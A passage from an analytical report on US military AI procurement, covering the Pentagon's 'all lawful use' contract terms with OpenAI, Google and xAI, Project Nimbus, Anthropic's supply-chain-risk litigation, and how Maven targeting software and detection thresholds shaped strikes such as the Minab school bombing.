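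Google's terms are known mainly from the news site The Information, which reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". According to PYMNTS, the two sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or to run autonomous weapons or choose targets for them, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The mention of target selection goes further than anything OpenAI has published. But the oversight condition can be read as applying to surveillance too, which would mean Google accepts domestic mass surveillance as long as someone supervises it.

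The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the agreement also gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google must adjust its safety settings when the government asks. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calls the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google defends the arrangement as access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the company has never confirmed the details and that The Information relied on one anonymous source. Another source, however, confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios.

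Less is known about xAI than about the other companies. According to a defence official cited in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), the company agreed to let the military use Grok on classified networks. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and no exceptions are publicly known. It also seems more willing than OpenAI to work on weapons. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes xAI as the only frontier developer bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, apart from OpenAI, whose bid is limited to software that translates voice commands into digital instructions.

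| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Autonomous weapons | May not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used for them without appropriate human oversight | No known limit |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance, perhaps unless humans oversee it | No known limit |
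| Who controls the filters | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, but it must adjust them on request | Not known |
| Evidence | Extracts OpenAI chose to publish | Press reports, largely from one anonymous source | A defence official's statement to the press |

Other suppliers seem to have accepted much the same standard. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. The Altoona Mirror (2026) reports that one company with a Pentagon contract told reporters its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but Google's reported terms suggest that the Pentagon did not hold every supplier to them.

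### Project Nimbus

Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon reportedly restricts the suppliers much more. Breese (2026) writes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. According to Misbar's (2025) summary of leaked finance ministry documents, which include a final version of the contract, the companies also may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service.

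The documents also require the companies to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court makes them hand over Israeli data. The companies reportedly do this by sending Israel's finance ministry a coded payment that identifies the country concerned. The Jerusalem Post calls this a "winking mechanism". Both companies have denied evading their legal obligations. If the reports are right, Israel and the two companies privately agreed on a way to get around the secrecy of another state's court proceedings.

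Google has described Nimbus differently. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a spokesperson said the ministries using it agree to follow Google's usage policy and that the work is not aimed at sensitive military workloads involving weapons or intelligence. Both accounts could be true if the ministries accept Google's rules but Google has given up the power to enforce them, in which case the rules would achieve very little.

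Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli intelligence unit, which reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon. If the leaked terms apply to the unit's work, Amazon had given up the right to disable services as Microsoft did. The Wire reports that Israel wrote these terms into Nimbus because it expected legal challenges over the technology's use in the West Bank and Gaza.

### How company policies changed, 2018 to 2026

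AI companies' own policies used to rule out much of this work. After the controversy over Project Maven in 2018, Google adopted AI principles that excluded technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, along with some kinds of surveillance. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until early 2024. By that November, a Fortune headline was calling military contracts "the new 'land grab'" for AI companies (Hays, 2024). Google dropped its ban in 2025, and a year later told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

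OpenAI and Google lifted their bans well before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" language in 2026. Refusing the Pentagon's terms now carries legal and business risks, as Fortune notes, but those risks can't explain the earlier change. The companies probably wanted to win government work, and they may also have changed their minds about national defence. Either way, nobody outside the companies had to agree to the change, and people who had relied on the old promises could do little except complain. A contract term is at least harder to drop, because the company needs the other party's consent.

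### Tillipman's critique, tested

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it a poor way to govern surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence. A contract is usually private and covers two parties for as long as they like, whereas a statute comes out of public debate and covers every supplier until the legislature changes it.

The public knows these contracts only through the extracts OpenAI chose to release, press reports of Google's terms and a leak about Nimbus. Even the government's lawyer could not say firmly what was in force on the refusal clause. Toh and Ayoub say the Pentagon often withholds from Congress basic information about which AI systems it is adopting and whether they work. Some secrecy makes sense, because knowing what a targeting system will refuse to do would help an enemy. But disclosing a rule against spying on Americans gives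 an enemy no such help, and OpenAI published its version without obvious harm.

Civilian purchasing has been more open. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a clause that would let agencies use AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Objections followed, mainly from companies with products to sell. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised version, issued in June for public comment, limits use to the purposes in each contract. The agency also scheduled a public listening session. Since most of the objections came from industry, the revision was not much of a victory for ordinary citizens, but anyone could read the draft and respond to it.

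Tillipman is also right that two parties can change a contract whenever they agree to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the March surveillance terms by posting an internal memo on social media, after employees had signed an open letter and users had begun a boycott. She sees this as a sign that no proper process exists. Public pressure also made the rule stricter in three days, much faster than Congress would likely have managed. But the same two parties could loosen the rule just as quickly, and might not announce it.

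Enforcement is the most serious problem for people outside the deal. Someone the Pentagon unlawfully watches may be able to sue under the Constitution or a surveillance statute, but generally can't sue over the Pentagon's breach of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI could treat the surveillance as a breach and end the contract, which gives the public some extra protection. But OpenAI would lose a valuable customer and might never learn of the breach. By the time it acted, the surveillance would already have happened. An Iranian civilian has even less protection, because the published limits on surveillance cover only Americans.

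Tillipman objects that under an "any lawful use" clause, the government decides for itself what is lawful and acts on that decision, with any dispute coming later. The same objection applies to statutes, because no judge reviews a strike before an officer approves it. A law passed by Congress would be public and would set the same rules whichever company supplied the AI, but the Pentagon would still interpret it first.

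Filters can block a use before it happens, which is why both Tillipman and OpenAI emphasise them so heavily. Tillipman notes that the published terms do not settle what happens if OpenAI's software blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the government would tolerate the safety stack because the models were good. The protection therefore depends on OpenAI staying ahead of its rivals.

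### The case for procurement

Supporters of using procurement to govern military AI reply that a contract can specify details that a general law leaves open. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), makes the fullest case for this approach. It recommends that militaries put responsible-use principles into the technical requirements before they invite bids. The contract can then settle what a supplier must prove about its product and who is responsible for particular failures. The report also calls on states to publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates and confidence thresholds. A contract could then at least record who chose those thresholds, and on what evidence.

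In an article for the Lieber Institute, Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, describes how a tender might make compliance with humanitarian law a condition of entry, using criteria that officials can check. Bidders would earn extra points for features such as traceable outputs. The contract would require the supplier to undergo a new legal review whenever an update changed the system substantially, and to make any changes the review required. If several large buyers set the same requirements, she argues, manufacturers would probably apply them to everything they sold, even to countries that had never asked for them.

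This is a good answer to the charge that contracts are too crude to govern AI, and it offers outsiders some indirect protection, though not a say in decisions. Neither work treats purchasing as sufficient. Allenhöfer sees it as a complement to binding law. Goussac and Boulanin think it works only if states deliberately design it for that purpose and can test suppliers' claims themselves. They also found it hard to establish how states are carrying out their commitments in practice.

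The Pentagon has been moving away from these conditions. *Governance as a "Blocker"* reports that the department's January 2026 strategy treats testing, security approval and contracting as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. The paper also warns that the purchasing workforce is shrinking. According to LexBlog, the department wants the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A serious legal review of each new model would be hard to complete in that time, especially with fewer people.

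Yet the October templates show that the Pentagon can set detailed standards for what it buys when its leaders care about the subject. Vendors have to supply documents showing that their models are ideologically neutral. Officials could use the same kind of form to ask how often a model mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

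## What did the Anthropic dispute show about who decides?

OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted some version of "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon's response led to two lawsuits that made far more information public than any of the deals that went smoothly.

### From the first talks to the blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than the public got. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on the dispute by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, records that the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. While those exclusions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

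In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged draft contract wording with Undersecretary Emil Michael for about three months. Meanwhile, Hegseth's January memo made the demand department-wide policy.

One of two incidents that soured the talks was a hypothetical question about whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official said Amodei offered to take a phone call and work it out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to Claude's use in missile defence.

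The other incident followed the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. The trial court found it undisputed that, before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

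On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

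On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

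Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced its conclusion, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". They never reached a deal, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had acted under two laws. Congress requires challenges under the newer law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

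| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
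| Main safeguards | A written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | The same finding, and notice to the supplier, which can come later if the matter is urgent |
| Ruling | Trial court in California set the designation aside on August 27 | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the older law is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found that Michael's assessment was based on a misunderstanding of the technology. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The Pentagon tests each new version before it is deployed. The government dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that it could not trust the company,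 largely because of what Anthropic had told the press. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The appeals court took a broader view of the risk. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The Pentagon cannot run an old model indefinitely, so it would depend on how Anthropic trained the next one. Bot Mutiny reports that Katsas held that good intentions make no difference, because the newer law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" requires deliberate subversion and deceit because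 it appears in a list with "sabotage", and so does not describe a contractor honestly enforcing its terms.

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, so the two rulings are compatible on the statutes, but they conflict over motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the appeals majority found that the Pentagon had acted only because Anthropic refused a contract term.

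The February 24 ultimatum gives the majority some support, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and tied it to the contract term. But Amodei had already published a long essay on AI abuses by democracies, and the press had been covering the dispute for weeks. The ultimatum also suggests that Hegseth was using the designation to pressure Anthropic into signing. Signing would have removed the risk that Anthropic would openly restrict the software, but not the risk of secret tampering, which the government's lawyers told Lin the Pentagon feared regardless of the contract's terms.

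### Where the case stands

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

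Until then the designation under the 2018 law stands, and its practical effect may be wider than its legal scope. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports the Justice Department's assurance to the California court that, under the older law, military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Yet after the appeals ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Cautious companies could bring about part of the boycott that Hegseth had announced, although the government concedes he had no legal authority to order it.

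A victory would make Anthropic eligible for the work again but probably would not restore its old position. The Pentagon says other models had taken over most of Claude's classified work before the appeals court ruled.

### Was Anthropic's refusal undemocratic?

Michael gave his main argument before the deadline, in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. He argued that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and everyone else complies. In his view, a company that adds its own policies on top takes a decision that belongs to elected officials, which he called "not democratic". He still wanted guardrails, but ones suited to military work, and gave the example of a drone swarm approaching a base too fast for people to react.

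This argument also has a practical version that doesn't depend on distrusting Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military relies on. Commanders would have to plan for the possibility of their supplier objecting. This was a serious concern while the Pentagon had no other model for classified work.

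The democratic argument is weaker than it sounds. The "all lawful uses" requirement came from a memo by Hegseth, not from a law passed by Congress. When Michael told reporters that rules on autonomy already existed, he meant the department's own regulations, which it can rewrite. Anthropic's limits also applied only to its own product. Contractors routinely restrict how the government uses their products, as Tillipman points out, and people don't usually regard that as making law.

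A sole supplier is a harder case because its refusal can have almost the same effect as a prohibition. But the remedy is to find a second supplier, and Hegseth told Amodei that he already had many to choose from.

His charge that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations also fits the facts poorly. The two exclusions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. It had little more control over the daily use of Claude than a fighter jet's maker has over the jet's missions. Its main influence was in how it trained the next version, which matters more for software that goes out of date in months than for a jet that flies for decades.

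### Did existing law already answer the question?

If the law already forbade both disputed uses, Anthropic's exclusions would have been redundant. The Pentagon came close to arguing this about surveillance. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If so, accepting the exclusion should have made little difference to the department. The two sides were arguing about what counts as mass surveillance and who would judge it.

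Amodei was concerned about surveillance that may well be legal. He told Michael that AI changes what the government can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency can buy location records on millions of people, but without AI it would need a great many analysts to turn them into a picture of each person's life. The shortage of analysts therefore protected people even where the law did not, and a capable model removes that protection without any change in the law. Surveillance law settles some of the question, but legislators wrote much of it when this kind of analysis required far more people.

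The law on autonomous weapons leaves even more open, since the Pentagon's directive doesn't ban them. Parnell also said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but he was describing its intentions in February 2026, which would not bind a later secretary. Under the duty of distinction, whether a model can lawfully control a weapon depends partly on how often it mistakes civilians for combatants. "All lawful uses" therefore can't by itself settle whether a model may control a weapon, because someone must first decide whether the model is reliable enough for that use to be lawful.

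### What Anthropic could claim to know

Amodei had a good claim to be heard on weapons, because a developer knows how its model was trained and has seen it fail in ways that customers may not have. He argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to run weapons without endangering soldiers and civilians. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that during the May hearing Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The judges were explaining why Hegseth might reasonably regard Claude as a risk, but unpredictability is also an excellent reason not to let a model fire weapons on its own. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, presumably including the ones that replaced it.

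Still, a maker that knows its product's faults has a strong reason to warn the buyer, but a weaker one to make the final decision. The Pentagon runs its own tests and could reach a different conclusion. Amodei also based his objection on what "today's technology" could do. If a later Claude proved more accurate than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse.

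Anthropic made a moral argument that dropping the limits would contradict the purpose for which its founders created it. That is a good reason for a company to refuse a sale, but it does not give anyone else a reason to accept the company's judgment as a rule for the whole military, and Anthropic did not ask them to.

Surveillance is different, because a more reliable model would make the problem worse. How closely a government may watch its own citizens is a political question, and Amodei has no more authority to settle it than any other American. He could reasonably refuse to help until the law was updated, but his argument that the law is out of date is an argument for new legislation.

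### Would Congress have done better?

Daniel Castro, a vice president at the think tank ITIF, reached that conclusion the day before the deadline in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026). He treats the dispute as a procurement disagreement in which neither side was wrong to take a position, since the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. He objects to letting whichever side has more leverage set the limits of military AI. He wants Congress to clarify those limits in law and the Pentagon to publish detailed doctrine on human control, with industry and civil society consulted regularly. He warns that if contract pressure can remove a safeguard, companies and officials will treat every safeguard as negotiable.

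Castro is right that a statute would have more authority than either man's preference and would last longer. He says less about what should happen until Congress acts, which could take years. He thinks the Pentagon should keep the final say over lawful uses, so for now his position gives Michael most of what he wanted. Unlike Michael, though, Castro thinks safeguards built into a model can usefully back up the Pentagon's own checks.

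The dispute also shows the risk of relying on Congress, which had already written rules for blacklisting suppliers. The older law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters without this explanation, and apparently no committee asked for it. In the 2018 law, Congress defined the risk so broadly that two of three judges found it covered an open disagreement over contract terms. Members of Congress have since proposed narrower rules for military AI, but broad wording and weak oversight could again leave the decision to the Pentagon.

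### Buying elsewhere and punishing a refusal

Everyone in the case accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told reporters that the solution was to "cancel the contract".

The Pentagon had one good reason to do more than end its own agreement with Anthropic. Claude also reached the military through Palantir and other contractors, so it would have remained in many systems. The appeals majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already allow the government to exclude subcontractors, and that nothing in the record showed why those rules would be inadequate.

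Even if the Pentagon was right about subcontractors, that could justify only a ban on Claude in military systems. It doesn't explain why the Treasury and the federal housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells to the army should not use it for unrelated commercial work, so those measures look like punishment.

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because she had suspended the measures in March. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's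 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military technology during a war.

The threat of losing billions could also influence other suppliers. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The evidence that this has happened is mixed. OpenAI won stricter surveillance terms only days after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, but it had already accepted "all lawful purposes", so it was asking for much less.

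The government had a narrower option than blacklisting Anthropic. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that President Trump issued a memo in June requiring vendors to get the government's approval before switching off, weakening or changing a model that soldiers rely on. The memo directly addresses Michael's fear of losing software mid-operation, and it applies to every supplier. If the White House had issued it in February, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to argue that it had to blacklist Anthropic.

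### How typical was this dispute?

Anthropic was an unusual supplier because it was the only company with a model on the classified networks, had plenty of other customers, and had already clashed with the White House over AI regulation and chip exports. Steven Feldstein, who studies AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, told reporters that the fight was as much political as military. A less outspoken company might have negotiated a quiet compromise, and a poorer one would probably have signed.

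The case shows that a government can remove a leading supplier within months when it has alternatives. It shows little about what happens when there are none, or about the many deals in which nobody objects and no court sees the contract. The legal outcome may also differ in other jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and Constantin points out that a European company refusing such work would therefore have only its contract to rely on.

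The judges ruled on whether Hegseth could exclude a supplier under particular American laws, not on who should set the limits on military AI. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would still be free to buy an unrestricted model from someone else.

### The people neither side represented

Michael and Castro both appealed to democracy, meaning American democracy. Neither proposed a role for people in the countries where the United States fights.

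Anthropic did only a little more for foreigners. Its surveillance exclusion protected Americans, and its military terms expressly allowed foreign intelligence work. Breaking Defense notes that Anthropic's general usage policy, by contrast, prohibited tracking anyone without consent, whatever their nationality. Foreigners therefore lost much of this protection when the customer was the Pentagon, which was far more likely to harm them than an ordinary business was.

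The weapons exclusion would have helped people abroad more, because they are the most likely to be harmed by an autonomous weapon's errors. But that protection would have depended on one company's view of its own product, and people abroad would have had no way to object if the company had changed its mind.

Catholic theologians, retired officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google all backed Anthropic in its case before the D.C. Circuit, and Thayer backed the Pentagon. No foreign government filed a brief, and neither did any group from a country where the military was using Claude. Under American procurement law, the judges had no particular reason to seek their views.

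## How do suppliers' and ministries' choices affect who is targeted?

Anthropic's deadline passed on February 27, 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. By every account published so far, people approved the American strikes, but software had already narrowed down what they saw. Someone had chosen which records the software used, the confidence threshold for flagging anything, and how much time an officer would get to check the results. The published contract terms cover almost none of those choices.

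The best-documented targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Palantir became the main industry partner in Project Maven after Google withdrew in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Extrapolating from Palantir's growth claims, CSIS estimates that the system has about 80,000 users today.

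American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the damage. The table divides the work a little differently to separate the points where software matters.

| Step | What the supplier mostly chooses | What the military mostly chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Which sources the platform can combine | What to collect, and how often to update target records |
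| Flagging possible targets | Training data, default thresholds, model updates | What counts as a target, and how many false alarms to tolerate |
| Ranking | How the software calculates a score, and what the screen shows first | Which targets matter most |
| Estimating civilian harm | How the software models a blast and displays civilians | How much expected harm to accept, and who checks the estimate |
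| Approval | How much evidence appears beside a recommendation | Who may approve, and how long they have |
| Strike | Which weapons the software proposes | Whether anyone looks again before firing |
| Review | What the software records | Whether to investigate, and what to publish |

It is often unclear which column a decision belongs in. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with a group of companies, so officers probably helped shape many features that look like a supplier's decisions. A government agency also oversaw the models that pick out objects in images. But the military has limited ability to inspect what it rents, as Toh and Mullins point out. It may therefore be responsible for a setting without fully knowing what the setting does.

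### One strike, step by step

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what is known about the cause comes from leaks, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October.

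The error began in the US Defense Intelligence Agency's data, which still listed the school as part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once belonged to the base, but according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, and publicly available satellite images showed that the building was now a school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that operations commonly relied on outdated imagery. The military was responsible for keeping the records current, but a supplier can help by designing a screen that warns officers when an entry is ten years old.

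According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's review, Maven then included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Both accounts could be right, since the label was wrong before any software used it. Just Security is concerned that software can make an old label look like a new finding by repeating it.

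Maven can also rank the aircraft or missiles available for a strike. CSIS mentions distance, fuel and time to strike as criteria for comparing them, but not civilian risk. Its list may be incomplete, and Maven can show where civilians are on the same map.

Officers have to estimate how many civilians a strike would harm, but even a careful estimate can be worthless if they are wrong about the building. An officer who believed the school was an empty military facility would have expected few or no civilian deaths. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. The government, not a supplier, made those cuts and the policy changes that Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for limiting civilian harm in 2025,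 and it also broadened the categories of targets and lowered the level of command that could authorise lethal force.

A military lawyer at each level of command is supposed to confirm that a target is lawful, but a lawyer who reads the same outdated entry will probably approve the target. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The legal check may also be partly automated. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) notes reports that the Pentagon was using AI in Iran to evaluate whether targeting was legal.

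Just Security counted three missiles at the school, while the UN mission counted two. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, and the second hit that room. If officers had programmed all the missiles in advance, nobody had a chance to check the target again between strikes.

Central Command received the investigation's findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported on plans to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. In the meantime, Central Command tightened its procedures and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

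### What a threshold does

The mistake at Minab was in a record about one building, but software that searches for people or vehicles can make mistakes across a whole population. It typically scores each person or object and flags those above a threshold.

Suppose 100,000 people live in an area, 1,000 of them are fighters, and a system set to a strict threshold flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians. It lists 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 fighters and 0.01 × 99,000 = 990 civilians. More than half the people on the list are civilians, even though the system wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred, because civilians outnumber fighters 99 to 1.

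Someone then loosens the threshold, so that the system flags 95 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of the civilians.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters listed | 900 | 950 |
| Civilians listed | 990 | 1,980 |
| Total listed | 1,890 | 2,930 |
| Fighters as a share of the list | 48% | 32% |
| Share of all 100,000 people classified correctly | 98.9% | 98.0% |

The change flags 50 more fighters and 990 more civilians, or about 20 civilians for each extra fighter, but it barely changes the system's overall accuracy. A supplier could truthfully advertise the strict version as almost 99 percent accurate, even though software that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate.

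The share of listed people who really are fighters depends on three quantities:

share = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *s* is the proportion of fighters the system flags, *f* is the proportion of civilians it flags, and *p* is the proportion of fighters in the population. A military can make the list far less accurate without changing the threshold by using the system where a smaller proportion of people are fighters. If only 100 of the 100,000 people are fighters, the strict setting lists 90 fighters and 999 civilians, so only about 8 percent of the people listed are fighters.

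A ministry can also change how accurate a targeting system appears by redefining who counts as a fighter. If it includes everyone who works for an armed group's civil administration, for example, many people previously counted as false alarms become correct detections. The system then looks more accurate even though it lists the same people, who may still be civilians under the law.

Officers may catch many of the errors before any strike. If they remove 80 percent of the civilians, 198 remain under the strict threshold and 396 under the looser one. If they are rushed and remove only 20 percent, 792 remain under the strict threshold and 1,584 under the looser one. Checking each of the 2,930 names in the longer list for half an hour would take 1,465 working hours, while checking each for 20 seconds would take about 16 hours. If the quality of checking stays the same, the looser threshold doubles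 the number of civilians left on the list. The threshold may be set in a menu that only a few engineers and officers ever open.

### What Maven's accuracy figures leave out

Nobody outside the programme can do this calculation for Maven. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a figure of about 80 percent for people, vehicles and types of building in the first combat trials. The tests probably differed too much to show that Maven got worse.

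None of these figures separates missed targets from false alarms, so the same accuracy rate could mean that Maven overlooks 40 tanks out of 100 or that it labels 40 tractors as tanks. Missing tanks mostly helps the enemy's tank crews, while mistaking tractors for tanks endangers the farmers driving them.

The 2024 figures may also be out of date, because the military may have replaced the models behind them long ago. ECS's *How AI Innovation Transformed the Battlefield* (2025), a brochure from a Maven contractor, says more than 2,000 models were validated during the company's work on the programme, so Maven has no single accuracy rate. Newer models may be much better, but an update can also make a model worse. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, explain that repeatedly tuning a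 model for one setting can weaken it in others, including places that were in its training data but where nobody tested it.

An attack can kill the wrong people even when the software's detection is correct. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home in the vehicle. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the men inside still needed to be identified, and even a perfect vehicle detector could not have done that.

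### How much did AI do in Iran?

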